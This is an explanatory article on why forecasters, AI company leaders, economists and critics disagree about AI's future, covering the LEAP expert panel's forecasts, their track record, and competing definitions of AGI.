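# Why people disagree about what AI will become

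## Who is arguing about future AI, and what about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. Most of the best-known systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and that companies then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI released one of them, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. Since then, company leaders, researchers, economists, forecasters, critics and ordinary users have argued about where AI is going. Some expect that before 2030 machines will outdo people at nearly every kind of thinking. Others expect AI to change almost everything, but over decades, as electricity did.

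As of December 2026, AI writes nearly all the code at many software companies, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in September. It also finds security holes in software. It has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, in 88 hours, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote, quoted by Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* AI does not yet run AI research from end to end. A chart that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in September about its own work showed zero at the highest level of automation.

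Four terms come up often in these arguments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, though writers set the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, institutions and people. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving its successors, which then improve theirs.

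*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of self-improving AI to the mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965, Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now also use "self-improvement" for much milder things. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, complains about this in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, since engineers have long used AI to help improve AI. Ball wants laws only against letting AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight.

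### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about "the future of AI" usually mix three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, how fast those abilities will spread through society, and whether the results will be good or dangerous. Even on the first question, there are several disagreements. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a talk that deliberately left society out, Toner (2025) identified three technical debates: how far current methods can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether future systems will remain tools.

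Law is a good test case because so much of the work is writing. Suppose Ann and Ben both believe, with reason, that an AI can do a lawyer's written work: find the precedents, read the contracts, draft the brief and proofread it. Justin Curl's *AI is just starting to change the legal profession* draws on interviews with ten lawyers and describes tools for each of those steps. The Washington Post editorial *AI could make lawyers cheaper. The legal cartel has other ideas* (2026) cites a randomized study in which AI raised law students' productivity by 50 to 130 percent on five of six tasks.

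Ann and Ben agree about what AI can do but disagree about how quickly law firms will adopt it. Ann expects firms to hand this work over within three years, while Ben expects it to take twenty. Ben can point out that the lawyers Curl met were missing out on gains from the tools even when they understood them, and that several described their firms as cautious. He can also cite legal restrictions. Most American states bar nonlawyers from owning law firms, and Tennessee's Supreme Court declined to loosen its version of the rule in October 2026. Other laws forbid unlicensed people to apply the law to someone's particular case, and nobody is sure whether a chatbot breaks them. In an abstract featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Engstrom on the Puzzle of Anemic Legal Tech* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom finds that consumer legal technology keeps lagging behind the rest of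 the economy even as AI grows more powerful.

Even if Ann is right and every firm has the AI by 2029, they can still disagree about whether clients will be better off. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes the outputs of legal work, such as motions and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute. Winning a lawsuit depends on being better than the other side. If both sides can produce twice as many motions, both may do so, and winning costs as much as before. Judges then have to read all of it, so they decide more slowly or delegate more to assistants.

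Curl and colleagues cite the precedent of discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other its relevant documents. Searchable digital files could have made it cheap. Instead, lawyers requested more documents and overwhelmed each other with them, and large companies reported that their average litigation costs in big cases rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues concede that there is too little evidence to show that digitization caused the increase. Ann can also reply that a will has no opposing side. And more than 70 percent of people whom debt collectors sue lose because they never respond, though many of the suits have no merit and responding is not complicated. Software that helped them respond would do good immediately, if the rules allowed it.

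Early figures do not show which of them is right. The Post's editorial board wrote that fewer hours have not meant lower bills, citing a 40 percent fall in hours per legal matter in 2026 while the average hourly rate at the hundred largest firms rose 8.1 percent, to $1,248. Together, those changes would cut a bill by about a third, so the board's conclusion needs data on what clients actually paid.

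A person's answer to one of the three questions can affect their answers to the others. For example, someone who expects superintelligence soon has less reason to study how slow institutions such as law firms buy software, because a superintelligence might find ways around those institutions or leave people no time to adapt them. But one answer does not determine the other two, and participants in the public debate combine their answers in some unexpected ways.

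### The parties

The leaders of AI companies expect a great deal from the technology and say openly that it could go badly wrong. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that companies must improve it more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, he asked Congress to let the government halt any model too powerful to contain easily. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people.

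Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for example, holds separate views on how capable AI will become, how quickly people will adopt it, and how dangerous it could be. At an Amazon conference around the same time, he said the next generation of models would be "like the smartest thing in the universe", as reported in TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026). He has become more modest about adoption. In an August interview, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) covers in Chinese, he admitted that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected a rapid upheaval of the software industry and had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He included himself, saying that he has OpenAI's coding agent but still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps to-do lists by hand. In TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he warns that people could lose control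 to AI, or that one person, company or country could gain far too much power through it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research and so speeding up its own development. Toner summarizes its dates at publication as AGI by 2027 and superintelligence by 2030. The broader fast-transformation view, that AI will automate AI research and remake the world within years or a decade or so, has firm adherents in late 2026, including some inside the companies. In May, Thompson (2026) reported in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put a 60 percent chance on the self-improvement threshold arriving by 2028. People who hold the view disagree about how to respond. Dario Amodei has offered to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model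 to improve its successors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than just slow down.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They hold that AI will change society at the pace people and institutions adopt it, and that people can and should stay in control of it. Narayanan still held this view in 2026, when he spoke of "decades, not months or years" in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* and said that he and Kapoor are not AI skeptics. In September he predicted that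 even complete automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no sudden break, because people would still do the work between those tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. Like the other camp, he worries that a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors could break human control, and he would rather regulate that loop than the amount of computing power a model uses.

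Some researchers doubt that current methods lead to general intelligence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) cites a survey in which most respondents from a scientific association for AI took a similar view. The successes of 2026 count against low expectations of these models, but they do not clearly refute LeCun because, as Toner pointed out, the companies were never only scaling up. They also kept adding new kinds of training, including training for reasoning. By May 2026, when Thompson quoted him, the AI researcher François Chollet was arguing more narrowly that AI still could not work without supervision and so had not taken over a single job from end to end.

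Economists usually argue about cost. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarizes in Noahpinion, accept that AI progress has sped up but find that each further unit of progress requires more research spending. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would make an intelligence explosion less likely, since a smarter AI would face harder problems. Smith counters with a November 2026 report by METR, an independent evaluator, whose staff guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic kept much of the data private, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

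Critics concerned with present harms object to the focus on future AI. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told Barfield in 2025 that he understood fears of runaway AI but worried far more about harms from existing systems, such as discrimination. He also suspected companies of advertising the danger to make others dependent on them. Salvaggio raised the issue of companies' interests again in November 2026, noting that METR's report came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. These critics do not always agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in schools, rejects their label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

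Professional forecasters share a method more than a view of AI's future. They put probabilities on events that have a date and a clear test, and they track their accuracy. Superforecasters are those with a measured record of unusual accuracy, mostly on geopolitical events. How well that skill carries over to a technology without close precedent is debatable.

Finally, the public uses AI and worries about it. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, told a meeting of historians in November 2026 that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, How to Think About Technology, 2026). The Business Times reported the same month that growing public concern about security and the economy had made safety laws more likely in the United States.

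### Five kinds of premise

People base these positions on premises, which are the beliefs they draw a conclusion from. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of premise, and Ann and Ben's argument contains all five.

"Hours billed per legal matter fell 40 percent in 2026" is a factual claim about the present. "AI could replace traditional lawyers by 2035", which Curl and colleagues quote from one lawyer, is a forecast. "When both sides of a lawsuit can work faster, both file more" is a claim about cause, and could be true whether or not lawyers ever adopt AI. "A chatbot that tells a tenant what her lease means is practicing law" depends on how practicing law is defined. Some legal scholars deny it, arguing that software is not a person and so cannot exercise legal judgment. "A human being should decide who wins a case" is a value judgment.

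The distinction is useful because each kind of disagreement calls for a different response. Koçak and colleagues suggest collecting data when people disagree about facts, devising tests when their beliefs about the world differ, and translating when they use the same word differently. When values conflict, more information is unlikely to help, and people may have to bargain. Disagreements about forecasts are hard to resolve because the data that would settle them don't exist until the forecast date. Until then, people argue mostly about causes.

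People also leave premises unstated, especially values and definitions. Ben may say only that AI will overwhelm the courts. That follows only if human judges keep reading every case, and he may never mention that he thinks they should. If Ann would accept a machine deciding small claims, she can cite any number of figures about faster drafting without addressing their disagreement over whether human judges should read every case.

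## How far apart are the forecasts, and is the gap closing?

Forecasts about AI are hard to compare when each speaker chooses the wording, the date and the degree of confidence. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks everyone the same dated questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has surveyed the panel about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three survey waves. By then, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public had taken part. Most earlier surveys of AI experts polled people who publish at AI conferences, whereas LEAP's experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Narayanan, who holds the normal-technology view, co-authored the white paper.

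Each wave has five or six questions, and panelists see in advance exactly what will count as the answer. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey. The institute also offers prizes for accuracy, scored so that panelists do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. This incentive for honesty matters because someone who talks about AI in public may also want to attract investors or alarm legislators.

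The people who accept such an invitation may not be typical. Employees of top AI labs made up 18 percent of the experts whom the institute invited but only 8 percent of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common, made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for this, and the main results barely changed. But the correction works only if the lab employees who responded think like those who didn't.

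### The spread among experts

The table gives the median expert's forecast (half the panel is above it and half below) and the forecasts that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the panel. All these forecasts come from Murphy and colleagues.

| Question | Lowest quarter, at or below | Median expert | Highest quarter, at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
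| The same by 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, 2030 | 9% | 18% | 30% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| AI-discovered share of sales of newly approved US drugs, 2040 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Change in US white-collar jobs, January 2025 to December 2030 | −4% | +2% | +5% |

These differences are large, but few experts expect AI to stay as it is. The survey showed panelists an estimate that Americans used generative AI in 2 percent of their work hours, and a later version of the same research put the figure for November 2024 at about 4 percent. At least three quarters of the experts expected use to reach more than double even the higher figure by 2030.

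Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. On the mathematics question, those who gave high chances most often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Most of those who gave low chances did not mention this, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, as saying that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Panelists had access to the same public statements but disagreed about whom to believe. On the general pace of AI, one expert saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the idea of rapid progress "unhinged".

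### Who disagrees with whom

Knowing an expert's field is little help in guessing their forecast. Murphy and colleagues found hardly any tendency for economists to be doubtful and AI company employees enthusiastic. They compared every pair of expert groups on each forecast where a higher number clearly meant more progress, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small, though, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences.

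Superforecasters' predictions are also close to the experts', and where the two differ, superforecasters usually expect less. They expected 8 percent of ride-hailing trips to be driverless in 2030, while the experts expected 20 percent. New drugs were an exception, with superforecasters expecting AI-discovered ones to make up 45 percent of sales by 2040, compared with the experts' 25 percent.

Company leaders expect much faster progress than the panel does. In January 2025 Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said AI was about 100 percent likely to exceed all humans combined by 2030. Hassabis was more cautious and spoke of five to ten years.

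*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's own dates for AGI, from Wave 8 in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert thinks it is as likely to happen by 2050 as after. The typical expert therefore sees roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, half of the 80 percent, so the forecast is overstated when people sometimes shorten it to "AGI by 2050".

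Part of the gap between the leaders' forecasts and the panel's may come from what each leader means by AGI. The comparison is also lopsided because it sets a few people who chose to run AI companies against the median of a large panel, which doesn't show the panelists who agree with the leaders.

The institute had also tried, unsuccessfully, to measure this gap. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The white paper first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of this scenario. But the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress.

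In a version of titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of panelists to recognize it if it comes, and 20 percent to call progress rapid even if it doesn't. She should forecast that about 36 percent of panelists will call progress rapid (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20). An expert who hadn't thought about how other panelists vote might write 23 instead. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody knows what the average answer means.

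After the criticism, the institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format by saying that it can score a forecast of a vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It added that its main findings rest on several other questions, a point titotal accepts. Still, the 23 percent figure is no use for comparing experts with company leaders. The AGI question has a milder form of the same problem, since it is about what a majority of panelists will say.

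Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objects that even in the slow scenario, some homes have robots that load the dishwasher by 2030. A panelist who expects less progress still has to choose "slow", and may take the scenario as a sign of what a cautious person should expect.

Short summaries of LEAP have caused trouble elsewhere too. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that the institute's blog post on Wave 5 left out nuance in the full report. Good Judgment has a stake in this, since it maintains the list of superforecasters and the question was when AI would beat them.

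The public mostly expects less AI progress than experts do. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts, and the public expected less in 71 percent of them and more in 21 percent. For example, the median member of the public thought that people would use generative AI in 10 percent of work hours by 2030, while the median expert said 18 percent.

On one question, people who expect less from AI also fear it less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, from May and June 2026. The median member of the public gave a 35 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62 percent, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent.

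Yet the public is also gloomier about AI overall. In Wave 8, 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and about 70 percent of superforecasters. The public and experts differed most on whether AI will make people better at solving problems, which 73 percent of experts expected but only 49 percent of the public. About two-thirds of both groups expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with about half of superforecasters. So the public's pessimism seems to be less about disasters than about what AI will do for people in ordinary life.

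### How much of the spread is disagreement?

About half of the spread in LEAP forecasts comes from each panelist's own uncertainty. On most questions with a numerical answer, panelists give low, middle and high figures. They see a one-in-four chance each that the truth will be below the low figure or above the high one. For work hours in 2030, the typical low and high figures were 9 and 28 percent.

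Murphy and colleagues used these answers to divide the total variation into uncertainty within each forecaster and disagreement between forecasters. They measured variation as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose three people forecast a percentage. Their mean forecasts are 10, 20 and 30, and each person's forecast has a standard deviation of 8, which measures how unsure they are.

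- Within each person, the variance is 8², or 64.
- Between them, the average of the three means is 20. The squared distances from it are 100, 0 and 100, so the variance is 200 ÷ 3, or 66.7.
- The total is 64 + 66.7, or 130.7. Uncertainty within people makes up 49 percent of it and disagreement between them 51 percent.

Those are the shares that Murphy and colleagues found among experts, across all the questions that let people express their uncertainty.

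Suppose the three talk until they all settle on 20, but none of them becomes any surer. The variance falls from 130.7 to 64, and the standard deviation from 11.4 to 8. Complete agreement would narrow the overall spread by only 30 percent. Policymakers who hope that agreement among experts will tell them what is coming would still face most of the uncertainty they started with.

The split between disagreement among forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty varies by question. Disagreement made up 35 percent of the variation in forecasts of work hours for 2025 and 47 percent for 2030. For AI-discovered drugs in 2030, it made up 59 percent. Among the public, disagreement averaged 63 percent across all questions, so members of the public were surer of their own forecasts than experts were, relative to how much they differed from one another.

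The calculation has limits. Murphy and colleagues had to fit curves to guess what panelists believed beyond their low and high figures. They could not include the Millennium Prize question because each panelist gave a single probability for it. If experts are overconfident, the panel's real uncertainty is greater than these shares imply.

In public arguments, people tend to state only the middle of their range, which makes it easy to miss that their forecasts can overlap. Someone who says "2035" and someone who says "2050" may each think the other's date quite possible.

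### How the forecasts have fared

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which settled the forecasters' question about mathematics. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed its panel between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of such an event by 2030. It happened about fourteen months after the survey.

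LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 20 percent scores (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, while a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.81 and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. The median expert therefore did worse than a forecast of 50 percent would have.

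The median expert gave the event a 20 percent chance, and events with that chance should happen one time in five, so a single event can't prove that forecast wrong. It is still evidence about whom to trust, because experts at the 75th percentile had thought the event five times as likely as those at the 25th.

Coding forecasts also fell short. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the Wave 4 survey from late 2025, in which panelists predicted scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, about five years ahead of the median forecast. The set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so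 the model had solved five, which is a small number on which to judge progress.

METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. When Wave 8 of the survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The rise from 1.5 hours was already more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert had expected for the year.

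The experts' long-term forecast seems to imply slower progress than their short-term one. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours, again at 80 percent success, by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and going from 3.4 to 8 each take a little more than one doubling, but the panel's median forecasts allowed about eight months for the first step and as much as four years for the second. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, and some panelists may have expected progress to slow. But the pattern would also arise if people adjusted their short-term forecasts to the latest news and left their long-term ones mostly unchanged.

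In its newest figures, from November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models at a 50 percent success rate. A system that succeeds half the time on day-long tasks may reach 80 percent only on much shorter ones, so these figures do not settle either forecast.

These misses are all in one direction, partly because of how such questions work. An event with a deadline of 2030 can happen early, but it can't be said to have failed to happen until 2030 is over. Early scoring therefore reveals forecasts that were too slow before those that were too fast. That can't be the whole explanation, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament, experts assigned probabilities of 21 to 44 percent to the scores that AI went on to achieve on three benchmarks, and superforecasters assigned only 7 to 20 percent.

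The forecasts that missed were also about what AI can do. A computer can check a proof or run a program immediately, without approval from a client, court or regulator. LEAP's questions about driverless taxis, new drugs and investment cover 2027 and later years, so the record provides much less evidence about adoption, the main basis for the normal-technology view. Someone could have predicted the Riemann proof and still expect law firms to take twenty years to adopt AI.

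Adoption and politics are also harder to score. In Wave 9 the median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, though a panelist who expected governments to step in quickly could reasonably see it as confirmation.

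Company leaders' forecasts are even harder to score, because the leaders seldom say how to judge them. Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. On most readings it did not, but Musk never said what would count. Amodei's forecast runs to the end of 2027, and people will probably argue then about what "almost all things" means.

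### Is the gap closing?

In Wave 8, the institute again asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040, a question it had first asked nine months earlier, in Wave 1. Panelists answered on a ten-level scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at Level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at Level 8 (a technology of the century), and the rise of humans at Level 10.

Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The public's average fell further behind both groups, and its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

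Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74 percent stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15 percent rose by more than one level, and 11 percent fell by more than one. One level is the distance from credit cards to electricity, so some of the 74 percent had still changed their minds a good deal. The 11 percent came to expect much less from AI during a period of fast progress.

Two groups' averages can also converge while the people within each group disagree as much as before. There is some sign that experts are moving closer to one another, since the share who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. Wave 8 closed six months before the Riemann proof, so none of these figures include its effect.

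Whether further progress will bring people's forecasts closer together depends on what they disagree about. If they disagree only about how fast AI will improve, events should settle it. In Wave 9 the institute separated the speed of progress from its risk by asking how likely a catastrophe would be under slow and under rapid progress. It defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. With slow progress to 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 5 and 10 percent.

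Some of the disagreement about risk is about how fast AI will progress, and people may revise their fears as they learn how fast it is moving. But panelists who imagined the same rapid progress still disagreed about what would follow. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before a deadlier one could happen.

Forecasts of AI's benefits raise the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, from June and July 2026. The median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would do much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting existing ones. Others thought AI could reduce the poverty itself.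 The panelists could not learn which view is right from faster progress in the laboratory.

The clearest evidence comes from economics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by only about 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0 percent or less. Even if progress is rapid, the economists expected growth of 3.5 percent in 2050, a rate the country has seen before. Differences between the groups were again small compared with those within them.

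Karger and colleagues asked every participant for the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for economic forecasts under each scenario. The answers showed that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and much less because they expected such AI at different times.

Suppose Ann and Ben, who disagreed earlier about how soon law firms will adopt AI, both expect growth of 4 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent otherwise. Ann gives rapid progress a 60 percent chance and Ben 10 percent, so Ann expects growth of 3.2 percent on average and Ben 2.2. A few years of AI results will bring their forecasts together by showing whether progress is rapid. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 20 percent chance and still expect 2 percent growth without it, but Ann expects 8 percent with it and Ben 3.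 Their averages are again 3.2 and 2.2, but evidence of rapid progress would now drive their forecasts further apart, toward 8 and 3. Karger and colleagues' results suggest that experts more often disagree in this second way.

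## Do the parties mean the same thing by AGI?

Karger and colleagues could separate disagreements about AI progress from disagreements about its effects because they gave everyone the same written scenarios. People who argue about AGI in public rarely work from a shared description. Altman expects AGI before January 2029. Someone who calls this absurd may disagree with him about what AI will be able to do by then, or may expect similar systems but not call them AGI.

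### Six definitions and one model

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter leaves open whether this includes physical work, such as laying bricks and bathing patients. If it does, AGI requires very good robots. "Most" is also vague, because work can be measured in tasks, hours or wages.

The LEAP panel's test covers only non-physical work but is much stricter about breadth. If a tax adviser's job contains 20 useful tasks, the system must beat a professional in the top tenth on at least 18 of them, at no more than five times the human cost, and then do as well in every other office job. The system is compared with the professionals of 2025, so the standard does not rise as people get better at working with AI. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement uses a different definition,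 under which AGI arrives in the first year that a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the human standard from the top tenth to the best, but a system could meet it while failing at several whole occupations.

In 2025 people from the two main camps agreed on a meaning for "strong AGI" in a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote it with three co-authors of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen). The essay uses the phrase "humans in the cloud" for systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything faster and cheaper.

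In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add the qualification that any kind of AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, so whether a model is AGI depends on where it is used. An AI with access to a law firm's files and a partner to correct its mistakes might learn to do a junior lawyer's job, while the same AI in a browser window could not.

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI with the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weighted them equally. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both got almost nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what they learn from experience.

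The loosest of the six definitions comes from an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the survey in Romanian. The survey defines AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

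OpenAI's Astra model is a good test case for the definitions of AGI. When it came out, OpenAI president Greg Brockman hinted that it might begin the era of AGI, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article from September 2026. The table applies each definition to Astra.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews survey | Probably | It does many kinds of intellectual work at a trained person's level |
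| OpenAI's charter | Arguable for office work, no if physical work counts | The system must be "highly autonomous" and beat people at most paid work |
| LEAP | Almost certainly not | A single office occupation in which top professionals still win is enough to fail |
| "Humans in the cloud" | No | It would have to match top people at learning and adapting, as well as at set tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | In part | The answer is a percentage, and full marks require lasting memory |
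| Narayanan and Kapoor | The question is incomplete | The answer depends on where Astra works and what it can learn there |

These verdicts are rough, but people who agreed on every fact about Astra would still reach different ones. LEAP's experts would be surprised by a "yes" soon. In spring 2026, the median expert saw only a one-in-four chance that most panelists would agree by 2039 that AGI exists, assuming they ever do, though the panel has underestimated AI before.

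### What is left without the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for arguments like this, in which both parties try to restate their disagreement without the disputed word. If they can't find a sentence that one accepts and the other rejects, they were probably arguing only about the word. Chalmers borrows an example from William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel can agree that he passes to its north, east, south and west but never gets behind its back, so they disagree only about what "go round" means.

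Suppose Ann says "We will have AGI by 2030" and Ben says "We won't". If Ann restates her claim without the word "AGI", she might say that AI in 2030 will answer almost any professional question better than most professionals but will still need someone to check its work on long projects. If Ben expects that too, they don't disagree about the future. Ann was using something like the Cybernews definition, while Ben meant humans in the cloud. But Ann might instead say that by 2030 companies will run whole departments without human staff. If Ben thinks they won't, they do disagree about the future, and they can start looking for evidence.

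Most of the dispute between the two main camps passes this test and can be stated without the term AGI. In *Asterisk*, using an agreed definition, both groups thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also doubted that a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they thought a system would need feedback from real-world use, which would limit how fast it could improve. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up sharply once AI automates AI research.

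Some of the same people have since forecast a narrower event, and a critic can reject their forecast without first settling what intelligence is. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. In November 2026 they all thought this was likely to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

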